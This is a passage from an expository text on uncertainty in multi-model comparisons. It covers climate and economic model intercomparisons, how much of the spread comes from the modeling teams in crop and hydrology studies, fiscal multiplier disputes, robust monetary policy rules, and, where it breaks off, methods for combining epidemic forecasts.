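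The researchers chose three parameters that every model could vary: population growth, productivity growth (measured as growth in output per person) and climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each team ran its model with five values of each parameter, centered on its own usual assumptions, for a total of $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ runs per model. They then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results to estimate the result for any other combination without running the model again. For temperature, the formulas reproduced more than 99.5% of the variance in the runs.

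Separately, they gave each parameter a probability distribution. The distribution for population came from an existing set of demographic projections, and the one for climate sensitivity came from a study that combined several lines of evidence. For productivity, they surveyed economists who study growth and used 13 complete answers. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with a million draws on each of the six formulas. The variation within a model's results measured parametric uncertainty, and the variation between the models' averages measured structural uncertainty.

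The total standard deviation for warming by 2100 was 0.95°C, while the standard deviation between the models' averages was 0.26°C. Someone who relied only on the disagreement between models would have underestimated the uncertainty by a factor of almost four. Gillingham and colleagues label their figures as fractions of variance but calculate them as ratios of standard deviations, so readers have to square them to get shares comparable to those in the climate studies.

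| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Models' share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

The social cost of carbon is the exception. Structural disagreement between the models was largest for this number, which is also the one regulators use most directly. Only three of the six models calculate it, and their median values were $18, $15 and $2 per ton. FUND, which gave the $2 median, has a very different equation for the economic damage from warming. Gillingham and colleagues had left damage parameters out of the exercise because the other three models don't include damages.

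Their general conclusion, that parametric uncertainty is larger than structural uncertainty, depends heavily on the distribution for productivity growth. Its standard deviation was 1.12 percentage points a year. Compounded over 90 years, one extra standard deviation of growth makes people about 2.7 times as rich, with large effects on energy use and emissions. In a sensitivity test, the researchers made each distribution 50% wider. Widening the one for productivity raised the standard deviation of warming within the models by about 28%. If the models' averages stayed the same, this would cut the share of the variance due to differences between models from 7% to about 5%. The split therefore partly reflects how unsure 13 economists were about productivity growth. The productivity runs also reached only the 83rd percentile of the economists' distribution, so the formulas had to extrapolate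 beyond it. When the researchers checked the formulas against a full Monte Carlo run of FUND, the standard deviations were accurate for everything except damages, where the error was 44%.

The structural term may also be too small. With their usual assumptions, the models projected between 3.75 and 4.25°C of warming in 2100, and Gillingham and colleagues suspected that the teams had revised their models toward similar baselines after earlier comparisons. The models differed more once the parameters moved away from those baselines. An extra degree of climate sensitivity added about two and a half times as much warming by 2100 in some models as in others. This difference is structural, an interaction like the one in the hand-worked grid, but the split counts only differences between the models' averages as structural, so most of it ends up in the parametric term.

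None of this justifies the practice they criticized. Even if the correct share for temperature were three times as large, the disagreement between the models would still leave out most of the uncertainty. But their study can't support a general rule that parameters matter more than equations.

### How far the shares can be trusted

Researchers still have to decide what belongs in which term. Effenberger and Knutti (2026), in *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate*, split model uncertainty into a part from global models and a part from regional models. A regional climate model simulates a small area in detail and takes the conditions at its edges from a global model. They had results for 31 of the 36 possible pairs of six regional and six global models over the Alps and the surrounding region. For changes in wind by mid-century, the choice of global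 model mattered more, except close to the mountains. For changes in sunshine, the regional model mattered more in spring and summer and the global model in autumn and winter. An energy planner can use this to decide which kind of model to add. But they used only one scenario and one run of each pair, so their split has no scenario term and the internal variability is spread over all the other terms.

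*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) starts from the same kind of split, between internal variability, differences between models and change over time. The researchers first subtract each model's long-run average, so a constant warm bias of two degrees adds nothing to the variance. That suits a study of fluctuations and trends, but the models could still disagree about the temperature itself even if the variance were small.

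A deeper problem with the scenario term is that the formula for $S$ gives every scenario equal weight, although scenarios carry no probabilities. If low emissions had a 90% chance in the invented grid and high emissions 10%, the scenario variance would fall from 1.44 to 0.52. The usual formula measures only how much the results differ across the scenarios that somebody chose to write. That may be what a government needs to know when deciding between two emissions policies. Since emissions are partly its own choice, the government might even leave $S$ out of its uncertainty and look at each scenario separately.

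The models are an ensemble of opportunity, so $M$ depends on which teams took part. Blanusa and colleagues began with large ensembles from five models to study extreme heat and rain. They removed one, the Canadian model CanESM5, because it warmed so strongly that they considered its climate sensitivity implausible. Removing it made $M$ much smaller, and model and scenario uncertainty then each contributed about 40% of the variance in extreme heat by the end of the century. The removal was defensible, but with so few models, one such decision can change the main result. Including several versions of one model can also distort $M$, because they are counted as if they were independent.

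Hawkins and Sutton noted that weather forecasters rarely find a simple relation between the spread of a set of predictions and the errors in those predictions. They thought each of their own estimates of uncertainty was probably a lower limit.

In climate science, $M$ still includes parametric uncertainty because separating it would require several centers to run their models with many different parameter values, and CMIP has no such set of runs. Better statistics also cannot remove the effect of the teams' habits and mistakes, because no two teams in the data ran the same model.

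## How much of the spread comes from the teams themselves

In an ordinary intercomparison, each model has one team. If one model predicts that a wheat field will flower after 200 days and another says 212, the gap might come from the equations, from the parameter values and settings the two teams chose, or from a typing mistake. The part that comes from people's choices and errors is called the modeler-driven spread. The result for model $m$ can be written as

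$$y_m = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_m,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model and $\beta_m$ the effect of the team that ran it. The comparison gives only the sum of the two effects, and adding more models doesn't help, because every new model brings a new team.

Researchers can separate the teams' effect on the spread from the models' by having several teams run the same model, so that any differences between those teams' results can't come from the equations. They can also give all the models identical inputs and settings, which leaves the teams little to decide, and see how much disagreement remains.

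### Ten modelers at Chicken Creek

Chicken Creek is an artificial catchment of six hectares in a mining area of eastern Germany, made by spreading two to three meters of sand over a clay base. *Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment (Chicken Creek)* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) describes how ten groups, each with a different model, predicted how much water would flow out of it over three years. The organizers gave every group the same data on terrain, soil and weather but withheld the measured flow. Predicted outflow ranged from 19 to 346 millimeters a year, and predicted evaporation from soil and plants ranged from 88 to 579. No model came close to the observed water balance over that period.

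The researchers concluded that the modelers' personal judgment was a major source of the differences. They couldn't show this statistically because each model had only one modeler, but they had a detailed account of what each person had done. Holländer, Bormann and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions*, report that most participants chose a model because they knew it, had it at hand or lacked time to try another. The user of SWAT, a model designed for much larger catchments, kept its default values to see how it would behave. The user of Catflow suspected that crusts on the soil surface might control the runoff, but left them out, believing the rules allowed only the supplied data. Someone who read the rules differently could have submitted a different prediction from the same equations.

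The next stage of the exercise gave better evidence about the modelers themselves. They presented their results to each other at a workshop, visited the site and predicted the flow again without receiving any new data, so any change came from what they had learned and decided. After the workshop and visit, they ranked soil crusts as the most important control on the catchment. The researchers concluded that a modeler's understanding of the system matters as much as the model, and that improving that understanding can help as much as collecting more data. They called the study a qualitative test because it had only ten participants.

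The modelers also made some of the same mistakes. All of them missed that the newly laid sand started out very dry, and none used the aerial photograph that clearly showed a network of gullies. Comparing the ten predictions with each other could not have revealed either problem.

### Several teams with the same model

To measure the team effect, an organizer needs more than one team using at least some of the models. In this invented example, three wheat models each have two teams, and the results are the number of days from sowing to heading, when the ears emerge.

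| Model | One team | Other team | Mean | Variance between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 199 | 201 | 200 | 2 |
| B | 204 | 208 | 206 | 8 |
| C | 207 | 217 | 212 | 50 |

If only the teams in the left column had volunteered, the variance between the results would have been 16. With only the other three teams, it would have been 64. In both cases a reader would probably have called it disagreement between models. (These variances divide by one less than the number of values, because the teams are a sample.)

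With both columns, the organizer can use a nested formula:

$$y_{mt} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_{t(m)}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{team}}.$$

The subscript $t(m)$ means team $t$ within model $m$. The team effect is nested because models have different parameters, so a choice made in one may have no equivalent in another. The estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{team}}$ is the average variance between teams using the same model, $(2 + 8 + 50)/3 = 20$. The variance of the three model means is 36, but this includes half the team variance because each mean averages two teams. Subtracting that half leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = 36 - 10 = 26$. The teams therefore account for 20/46, or 43%, of the total variance.

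Crop modelers have data on this because some open calls attracted several users of the same model. In *How well do crop modeling groups predict wheat phenology* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2021), 27 groups predicted when winter wheat in northern France would reach two growth stages. They all received the same weather, soil and farming data, along with observed dates from 14 combinations of site and year. Each group calibrated its model in its usual way, adjusting parameters to fit the observed dates, and then made predictions for eight other combinations whose dates it never saw. The groups' errors averaged seven days and ranged from three to 13.

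Three of the models were each used by more than one group. The standard deviation was 5.6 days between groups using the same model and 8.0 days between models. The study withheld the models' names because groups using the same model got different results, and it recommended calling such exercises "modeling group" intercomparisons.

The groups also filled in a questionnaire about their calibration. Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues found in *The chaos in calibrating crop models* (2021) that four groups using the same model had average errors of 3.9, 4.9, 6.8 and 12.8 days on the French calibration data. In a parallel exercise with Australian wheat, three of those groups minimized squared errors, but one fitted two growth stages, another fitted three, and the last included further stages as well. Three users of another model adjusted nine, four and two parameters. Some groups in the exercises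 used a search algorithm, others tried values by hand, and a few had no explicit measure of the best fit. Most of these choices have advantages. For example, fitting more stages reduces the risk that a model gets one date right for the wrong reason, but can make it less accurate for the dates that matter most.

In the French study, squaring the two standard deviations attributes about a third of the variance to the teams. That is too low, because most models were used by only one team, so the effects of that team's choices were counted as differences between models. Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025), in *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, applied the nested formula to the French and Australian results. On average, the teams' parameter choices accounted for 69% of the variance and the model structures for 31%. The teams' share ranged from 24% for the date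 of maturity in Australia to 93% for one of the French dates.

These averages exclude the date when seedlings emerge. The groups had no observations of that date to fit and relied on default values, and their share was 41%. Calibration is meant to bring a model closer to the data, but it also gives each team more decisions to make.

The 69% is a rough estimate, because only three models had more than one group and none had more than four. In the nested analysis of the French data alone, the groups' share was 80 to 93%. Correcting the earlier estimate of a third by hand, as in the invented example, raises it only to a little under half, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the analyst treats the few models with several groups. Wallach and colleagues got 69% again when they compared each group's usual calibration with a second one done by a common procedure. But they took the variance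 between models from the original analysis, so the check was not fully independent.

Earlier crop studies had mostly found that model structure mattered more than parameters. In those studies, one research group generated all the parameter values for several models, for example by drawing them from an assumed range. The results therefore left out how groups differ in which parameters they adjust and how they adjust them. A Monte Carlo analysis run by a single team also leaves out these differences.

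Confalonieri, Orlando and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty in crop model predictions*, controlled more closely who used which model, arranging 20 users and five crop models in a randomized design with four replicates. Randomization matters because, in an open call, more skilled teams might prefer certain models, and the effect of their skill would then be attributed to the models. For maize, which the models represented well, users explained 14% of the variance, and differences between models were statistically significant in only 30% of cases. For rapeseed, which modelers had studied much less, the models fitted worse and generally differed significantly. The researchers suggest that when all the models suit a crop, differences between users can hide differences between the equations. However, the users were students, as Wallach and colleagues point out, and probably had less expertise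 than the groups in the wheat studies.

Common instructions can remove some of the team effect. When Wallach, Palosuo and Thorburn had 19 wheat teams recalibrate their models with a shared procedure, the variability between teams fell by 22% and the prediction error by 11%. The fall in error matters because teams could also agree more closely by all using the same bad method. Most of the spread remained, probably in part because the procedure standardized which parameters to adjust but not all the default values.

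### Identical inputs and settings

Recruiting several teams for every model is expensive, and many models have only one experienced team. In *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison*, Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2025) instead removed as many of the teams' choices as they could. They compared GenX, Switch, Temoa and USENSYS, four open-source models of the US electricity system. Each finds the cheapest combination of power plants, transmission lines and storage that meets demand. They divided the continental United States into 26 zones and covered the years to 2050.

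Schivley and colleagues separated scenarios, such as current policies or a path to net-zero emissions, from configurations, the choices a user makes when setting up a model. These choices include whether power plants close at a fixed age or when they stop covering their costs, and whether the model plans each period separately or accounts for all later ones. The researchers argue that in other comparisons, much of what readers take for differences between models comes from teams choosing different configurations.

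They harmonized the models in three stages. First, they agreed on common assumptions and prepared the inputs with one data tool, PowerGenome. They then ran the net-zero scenario with a basic configuration and traced differences in the results to their causes. Finally, they repeated this for other scenarios and configurations.

Teams that shared a data source still got different results. In most cases, the remaining differences came from errors in the input data, unintended differences in configuration, or small differences in how the models handled investment periods and plant closures. The teams had to agree to use the same cost of capital for plants, lines and pipelines, and to let nuclear and coal plants vary their output. Some models needed the cost of a plant as a lump sum and others as an annual payment, so the teams had to convert even shared figures carefully. The researchers found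 it especially hard to tell whether a difference came from a misread parameter or from the model itself.

Since the models also calculate costs differently, the researchers used GenX to price every model's investment plan. Total costs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3% between models, both under current policies and in the net-zero scenario. Across all models and configurations, costs within a scenario generally stayed within about 10% of each other. The configuration therefore affected cost much more than the choice among these four models did.

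The effect on the plans was larger still. Letting unprofitable plants close early immediately removed about half of the existing coal capacity under current policies and 85% in the net-zero scenario. Adding limits on how quickly plants can start up and change their output raised emissions under current policies (by 10% in 2050) but lowered them by 8 to 12% from 2040 in the net-zero scenario. An analyst who knew only that two studies used different models might easily attribute differences like these to the models' equations.

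All four models minimize cost, so once they have the same prices, demand and constraints, they are solving almost the same mathematical problem, and correct programs should find nearly the same minimum. Their close agreement on cost is therefore good evidence that the programs work, but it doesn't show that utilities and governments actually choose the cheapest system, or that a model with a different theory of investment would agree. Structure can matter even among electricity models. Schivley and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by van Ouwerkerk and others in which different treatments of storage and plant operation led to substantial disagreement under harmonized scenarios.

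The teams also kept adjusting the inputs and models until no large, unexplained differences remained. That was the purpose of harmonization, but it means the final gap doesn't show how far apart four teams would be if they worked separately. The study gives no comparable gap from before harmonization, so we don't know how large a team effect harmonization removed. Plans with nearly equal costs can also differ in what gets built and where, so the 0.2% gap doesn't measure agreement about where to put a power line.

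One error went uncorrected through all three stages. The study set its 2027 emissions target at 847 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the source study's figure for 2025, instead of the correct 494 million. Every model used the same target, as with CMIP's faulty ozone file. The researchers acknowledge the mistake in an appendix.

### Mistakes, judgment and wanted answers

The studies so far combine different kinds of team effect. A team may enter a cost in the wrong unit, a mistake it would correct if someone pointed it out. It may fit three growth stages where another team fits two, and defend that decision after hearing the objections. Or it may choose the setting that gives the answer it or its funder would like.

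Comparisons often expose mistakes that the teams don't share, because an odd result gives a team a reason to check its work. *Scientific and Human Errors in a Snow Model Intercomparison* (Menard et al., 2021) describes a project with 27 snow models in which human errors caused anomalous results and many resubmissions. The teams were specialists working on their own subject, so such errors are probably common in studies that nobody compares with others. The final results of an intercomparison also understate how often teams make mistakes, because the teams have already corrected the ones they found.

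A small mistake can go unnoticed if the result still looks reasonable, and it then counts toward $\sigma^2_{\text{team}}$ along with the defensible choices. Wallach and colleagues treat every group's parameters as plausible because a practicing research group chose them, but a mistyped value would enter the formula in the same way. The 69% therefore measures everything the groups did differently, not only reasonable disagreement about calibration.

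The effect of the teams' judgment is easier to measure when the organizers know which decisions the teams face. The organizers can measure the total effect by having several teams run the same model, or the effect of a single decision by having one team run the model under each setting. The two methods can give different results. Schivley and colleagues tested the settings they had thought of, while the wheat groups made choices that no organizer had listed in advance.

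A choice made to get a preferred answer is much harder to recognize, because a careful team can find one that is also defensible. For example, under current policies, letting unprofitable power plants close lowers emissions at first but raises them from 2045, compared with closing plants at a fixed age. An analyst who wants current policies to look effective could let unprofitable plants close and end the graph in 2035. Another modeler might make both choices for good reasons and get identical results, so comparing results could not distinguish the two. If most teams prefer the same answer, their choices may even bring the results closer together, as happens in herding.

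Organizers can make such choices harder by withholding the observations used to test the models. The wheat groups had never seen the evaluation dates, so they could not adjust their parameters to fit them, and the Chicken Creek modelers didn't know the measured flow. Observations of the electricity system in 2050 don't exist yet, so for projections like that it is more useful to require every team to run both closing rules and report both results to the same final year. Readers can then see how much the choice of rule matters without working out why a team preferred one.

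## Comparing macroeconomic models of policy effects

A government planning a stimulus wants to know the fiscal multiplier, which is how much output will rise for each extra dollar it spends. Most models in the 1970s macroeconomic seminar roughly agreed on this number, but later estimates differ so much that *Clearing Up the Fiscal Multiplier* calls the literature a "morass", in which similar models and data lead to sharply different conclusions.

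### Why models give different multipliers

Much of the disagreement comes from four assumptions: how the central bank responds, how long the stimulus lasts, how many households can't borrow, and whether people expect higher taxes later. A deliberately crude formula shows how these assumptions interact.

Suppose the government spends $\Delta G$ more. For each extra dollar, households that can borrow cut their own spending by $h$ dollars, because they expect to pay for the stimulus in taxes. Households that can't borrow receive a share $c$ of any extra income and spend all of it. The central bank raises its interest rate by $k$ percentage points for each 1% of extra output, and each point lowers private spending by $b$% of output. The change in output is then

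$$\Delta Y = (1-h)\,\Delta G + c\,\Delta Y - bk\,\Delta Y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta G} = \frac{1-h}{1-c+bk}.$$

The values below are invented, with $b = 0.5$ throughout.

| Case | $c$ | $h$ | $k$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year stimulus, central bank responds | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Central bank holds its rate | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 |
| More households can't borrow | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
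| Both changes together | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Households expect the spending to last for decades | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.42 |

The assumptions reinforce each other. Raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the multiplier when the central bank responds, but 0.56 when it holds its rate. Two teams that disagree about borrowing might therefore get similar results for an ordinary year and very different ones for a slump in which interest rates are stuck near zero.

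The formula leaves out inflation. If a stimulus raises expected inflation while the central bank holds its interest rate steady, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and private spending may rise. A stimulus that lasts a few years can then have a larger effect than a very short one, although a permanent stimulus brings the largest tax bill.

In *Understanding the Effects of Government Spending on Consumption*, Galí, López-Salido and Vallés (2004) added households that spend their current income and can't borrow to a standard New Keynesian model, in which people plan ahead but firms can't change all their prices at once. Models in which everyone plans ahead couldn't easily explain how consumption had responded to government spending. The extended model could explain it, but only because it combined these households with slow-moving prices and government spending financed by borrowing.

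### Policymakers who believe different models

In the mid-1980s the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, hosted a comparison of models of the world economy. Ralph Bryant and Dale Henderson asked the people responsible for twelve leading models to simulate the same policy changes, including more government spending and a larger money supply, first in the United States and then in the other industrialized countries. The modelers were to hold all other policy instruments constant. The results appeared as a book in 1988.

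The models' estimates of the effects of monetary policy differed widely. *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (Frankel and Rockett, 1986) reports that a 4% increase in the US money supply raised US output in the second year by 0.1% in one model and by 3.0% in another. Output in the other industrialized countries rose in five models, fell in six and barely moved in one.

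The models disagreed in places that economic theory would not have predicted. Frankel (1988), in *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, points out that theorists had long debated whether a fiscal expansion raises or lowers output abroad, yet a US fiscal expansion raised it in ten of the twelve models. Standard theory was much clearer that a monetary expansion improves a country's trade position by weakening its currency. But in eight of the eleven models that reported this effect for the United States, the trade position worsened, because higher incomes raised imports by enough to outweigh the benefit of the cheaper dollar.

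Frankel and Rockett used the results to ask what happens when governments negotiate while believing different models. Each government wants to minimize a loss,

$$W = y^2 + \omega x^2,$$

where $y$ is the distance of output from its target, $x$ the distance of the current account (roughly, the trade balance) from its target, and $\omega$ the weight on the second goal. Without a deal, each central bank sets its money supply taking the other's as given. Each then looks for a joint change that would reduce its own loss according to its own model, and they settle on the one that maximizes the product of their expected gains. To find out whether the deal really helps, the researchers put the agreed money supplies into a third model, which stands for the true economy.

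The two governments can nearly always find a deal that both expect to gain from. In one of Frankel's examples, the Americans believe the Federal Reserve's multi-country model, the other governments believe the OECD's, and they agree to expand together. If any of three other models in the exercise is correct, the agreement leaves both sides worse off.

The published version, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree* (Frankel and Rockett, 1988), used ten models, which gives 1,000 combinations of the model Americans believe, the model foreigners believe and the true model. Monetary coordination improved US welfare in 546 of them. In 100 combinations the Americans believe the true model, so a deal they expect to gain from does help them. Of the other 900, coordination helped in 446, slightly less than half.

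That count treats ten available models as equally likely and assumes that each government is certain of its own model, so it isn't the probability that a real agreement will fail. Holtham and Hughes Hallett, in *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty*, also used ten of the Brookings models and found the gains from cooperation quite sensitive to the choice of model. They proposed that governments choose the model and the policy together, to protect the gains if the model is wrong. Frankel found that when coordination did produce gains, they were usually small compared with what a country could gain by itself from a better model. He saw exchanging information about multipliers as a separate reason for governments to cooperate.

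### The dispute over the 2009 stimulus

In early 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists for the incoming Obama administration, published estimates of how a large stimulus would affect output and jobs. Congress soon approved a $787 billion package. *New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers* (Cogan, Cwik and colleagues, 2009) replied that the estimates came from older Keynesian models and weren't robust. In a widely used New Keynesian model, the effects on GDP and employment were only one-sixth as large.

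The two sides also made different assumptions about the central bank. In a passage quoted in Econbrowser's *The Great Multiplier Debate, New Keynesian Edition* (2009), the critics describe Romer and Bernstein's assumption as essentially a fixed interest rate and call it highly questionable. They changed it before simulating a permanent increase in government purchases in the alternative model. A reader who saw only the two final numbers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the equations and how much from the interest rate assumption.

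Each side had a point about the interest rate. The Federal Reserve had already cut its rate almost to zero and was unlikely to raise it soon, so assuming a fixed rate was reasonable for a year or two but much harder to defend for a permanent increase in spending. In *Discussion of New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers*, Lindé (2010) thought the critics' smaller multipliers were more in line with the empirical literature.

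A comparison among policy institutions separated these questions better. *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models* (Coenen, Erceg and colleagues, 2012) ran the same fiscal shocks through seven models from the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission, the OECD and the Bank of Canada, and compared the results with two academic models. The shocks covered seven fiscal instruments, including government purchases, transfers and several taxes. The models agreed considerably on both the absolute and relative sizes of the multipliers.

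The teams simulated the same shocks but kept many of their models' own parameters. In an appendix, Coenen and colleagues list long-run productivity growth between zero and 1.5% a year and real interest rates between 2 and 3%. The teams therefore didn't have to harmonize everything for their results to agree.

The IMF's 2010 version of *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models* found that a stimulus works best if it lasts for some time and the central bank doesn't raise interest rates in response (monetary accommodation). In the invented example, accommodation raises the multiplier from 0.82 to 1.40. If people think the stimulus is permanent, the initial multiplier is much smaller. Models that agree under the same assumptions can therefore produce very different results when their assumptions about interest rates and duration differ. Such differences probably explain some of the 2009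 dispute.

Still, all seven models share a New Keynesian outlook, so they could be wrong together, like the Keynesian models of the 1970s. There is a sign of this in their results on public investment. A passage from the IMF version, quoted in TASC's *IMF et al on Fiscal Stimulus* (2010), reports roughly similar multipliers for government investment and government consumption, both clearly larger than those for tax cuts and general transfers. Gechert's meta-analysis of 104 studies, *What fiscal policy is most effective?* (2013), also found that spending has a larger effect than taxes or transfers, with a multiplier close to one, but its multiplier for public investment was about 0.5 higher than for spending in general. This estimate could be wrong too, since it relies on adjustments for differences in study design. But the institutions' comparison alone would have given readers no reason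 to suspect a disagreement.

### Putting one policy rule into every model

Most macroeconomic models contain a policy rule, an equation for how the central bank sets its interest rate. If two models have different rules, their responses to a stimulus or any other shock will differ even if they describe households and firms identically. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, an archive whose models all run on one software platform, lets a researcher give the models the same rule.

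The first step is to get each model running and check it against its builders' published results. Next, the researcher defines a few common variables, such as the interest rate, inflation and output, in terms of each model's own variables. This matters because one model may report inflation over a quarter and another over a year. The researcher then deletes each model's own policy rule and inserts a common one, for example

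$$i_t = \rho\, i_{t-1} + \alpha\, \pi_t + \beta\, y_t + \eta_t,$$

where $i_t$ is the interest rate, $\pi_t$ inflation, $y_t$ the output gap (the difference between output and its normal level) and $\eta_t$ an unexpected change in policy. The coefficient $\rho$ makes the central bank move gradually. Finally, every model receives the same shock, such as a one-point rise in $\eta_t$ or an equal increase in government spending, and the researcher compares the paths of the common variables.

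The substitution can reverse a ranking. In the multiplier formula, suppose Model A has $c = 0.3$ and a central bank with $k = 1$, while Model B has $c = 0.5$ and a stricter central bank with $k = 2$. With their own rules, the multipliers are 0.82 in A and 0.65 in B. If both use $k = 1$, A's multiplier is still 0.82, but B's rises to 0.98. B's households respond more strongly to a stimulus, but under B's own rule the stricter central bank more than offsets this.

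When the models all use the same policy rule, any remaining difference between their results can't come from the rule. But a model's builders may have estimated its parameters together with its original rule, so the model may fit past data less well with the common one.

An early version of the Macroeconomic Model Data Base had 38 models, according to Dynare's *Volker Wieland's macroeconomic model database*. The database's *MMB release 3.4.1*, published in December 2025, brings the total to 169. Some of these are variants of the same model. *MMB release 3.3* (2024), for example, added four versions of the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model that differ in how people form expectations.

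Recent additions apply the same idea to tariffs and energy prices. Two of the new tariff models each have two versions, one in which the central bank responds to consumer prices and one in which it responds to producer prices. A tariff directly raises the price of imported goods, so the choice of price index can change how strongly the bank reacts. Researchers can measure that effect by comparing the versions, since the rest of the model is unchanged. An offshoot of the project provides an online platform for comparing models that combine epidemics with the economy.

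### When different models give similar answers

*Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2012) used the database to compare three well-known models of the US economy, including one Taylor published in 1993. The models differ in structure, estimation method and the period their data cover, but an unexpected change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate had surprisingly similar effects in all three.

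The finding may be robust, since three groups reached it in different ways. Or the groups may agree because they all fitted their models to overlapping records of one economy. A model with a very different response to interest rates would have fitted those records badly, and its builders would probably have revised it before publication.

An earlier comparison suggests that shared data doesn't fully explain the agreement among Taylor and Wieland's three models. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, put a common rule into four models estimated on essentially the same US data. All four roughly reproduced the observed persistence of inflation and output. But after an unexpected one-point rise in the interest rate, the largest effect on output came after one to four quarters, depending on the model, and the largest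 effect on inflation after three to nine. Models fitted to the same history can therefore still disagree about the effects of policy, which makes the agreement among Taylor and Wieland's models more informative. Three models are still a small sample, however, and one of them also appeared in the earlier comparison.

The agreement also didn't extend to policy rules. Taylor and Wieland calculated the best rule for each model, but these rules differed and weren't robust when applied to the other models. An unexpected change in the interest rate is usually small and temporary, and people in the model expect the central bank to return to its old rule. Changing the rule itself changes what they expect for years ahead, and there are far fewer historical examples of such changes. I would trust the three models much more on the effect of a surprise half-point rise than on the effects of a new monetary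 regime.

### Choosing a policy that works in several models

A central bank that can't tell which model is right can look for a rule that performs tolerably in all of them. Levin and colleagues tried this with their four estimated models and a small theoretical one. They scored each rule by the loss

$$L_m = \operatorname{Var}(\pi) + w \operatorname{Var}(y),$$

where $m$ is the model and $w$ the weight on keeping output steady relative to keeping inflation steady. They also limited how much the interest rate could jump around. After finding the best rule for each model, they tested it in the other models, and then searched for the rule with the lowest average loss across all five.

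An invented case with three models shows why the average can favor a rule that isn't the best in most of them.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Rule 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Rule 1 performs slightly better than Rule 2 in models A and B but fails badly in model C. If A and B are equally likely, the central bank has a lower expected loss under Rule 2 once C has more than about a 5% chance of being right.

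Some rules fail in a more basic way, because they leave the model without a single stable solution. If people expect higher inflation and the central bank's rule doesn't respond in the right way, that expectation alone can cause inflation to rise. In each of the four estimated models, this happened when the bank hardly reacted to forecast inflation, which helps explain why New Keynesian economists objected to a fixed interest rate in 2009. It also happened when the bank reacted strongly to forecasts far into the future. Levin and colleagues tested ten rules from published research, several of them developed by central bank analysts. Only two gave a unique solution in all five models. Another rule, which reacted very aggressively to forecast inflation almost four years ahead, didn't give a unique solution in any of them.

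The comparison also showed a risk of relying on a single model. When the central bank cared equally about inflation and output, a rule that ignored the output gap increased the loss by only 11% in the estimated model with the most persistent inflation, but by 407% in the Federal Reserve's own model. Both figures are relative to the best simple rule that responds to current inflation and output. A bank that used only the first model might have concluded that it could safely ignore output.

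Levin and colleagues, including Wieland, recommended that central banks respond to forecasts of inflation no more than a year ahead, respond to the current output gap, and change interest rates gradually. In the 2009 version of their study, Taylor and Wieland found instead that rules without any gradual adjustment were more robust across their three models. These comparisons test a rule's robustness only across the models they include.

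The financial crisis of 2008 showed how serious this limitation can be. The small theoretical model in the Levin study has one equation for prices and one for spending, and its only financial variable is an interest rate, so no bank can fail in it. The larger models have more detail, but the study scored the rules against disturbances estimated from earlier US data, not against a collapse of the banking system, so averaging the losses over five such models could not prepare a central bank for that kind of collapse.

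Economists have since put more finance into their models. IMFS's *New version of "Macroeconomic Model Data Base" offers more than 150 models* (2020) mentions new models with systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads to the rest. The database gained epidemic models in 2021, after COVID-19 had arrived, and models of energy shocks and tariffs in 2025, after prices had surged and trade wars had begun. One of the energy models dates from 2013, so modelers could have included its mechanism earlier.

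Levin and colleagues describe another approach, robust control, in which a policymaker starts from one model and limits the worst damage that errors in it could cause. This protects against errors that no rival model represents. But someone still has to decide how large an error to allow for, and a policymaker in 2006 who allowed only for errors as large as those of the previous twenty years would have set the limit too low.

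## Combining the models, and the accuracy record in epidemics

A central bank can use several models to look for a policy that works tolerably in all of them. Epidemic hubs instead combine several teams' probability distributions into one. The method they use determines how much of the teams' disagreement shows in the final interval. Epidemics are also an unusually good test of combined results, because new data arrive every week and the hubs archive each submission before anyone knows the outcome.

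### Two ways to average

Suppose two teams forecast next month's hospital admissions in a town. Both use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but one centers it on 100 admissions and the other on 200.

The linear opinion pool averages probabilities. For any number of admissions $x$, it averages the probability that each model gives to an outcome of $x$ or fewer:

$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x),$$

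where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of model $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, here one half. Quantile averaging works on the values instead. For any probability $p$, it averages the models' quantiles:

$$F^{-1}_{\text{quantile}}(p) = \sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(p).$$

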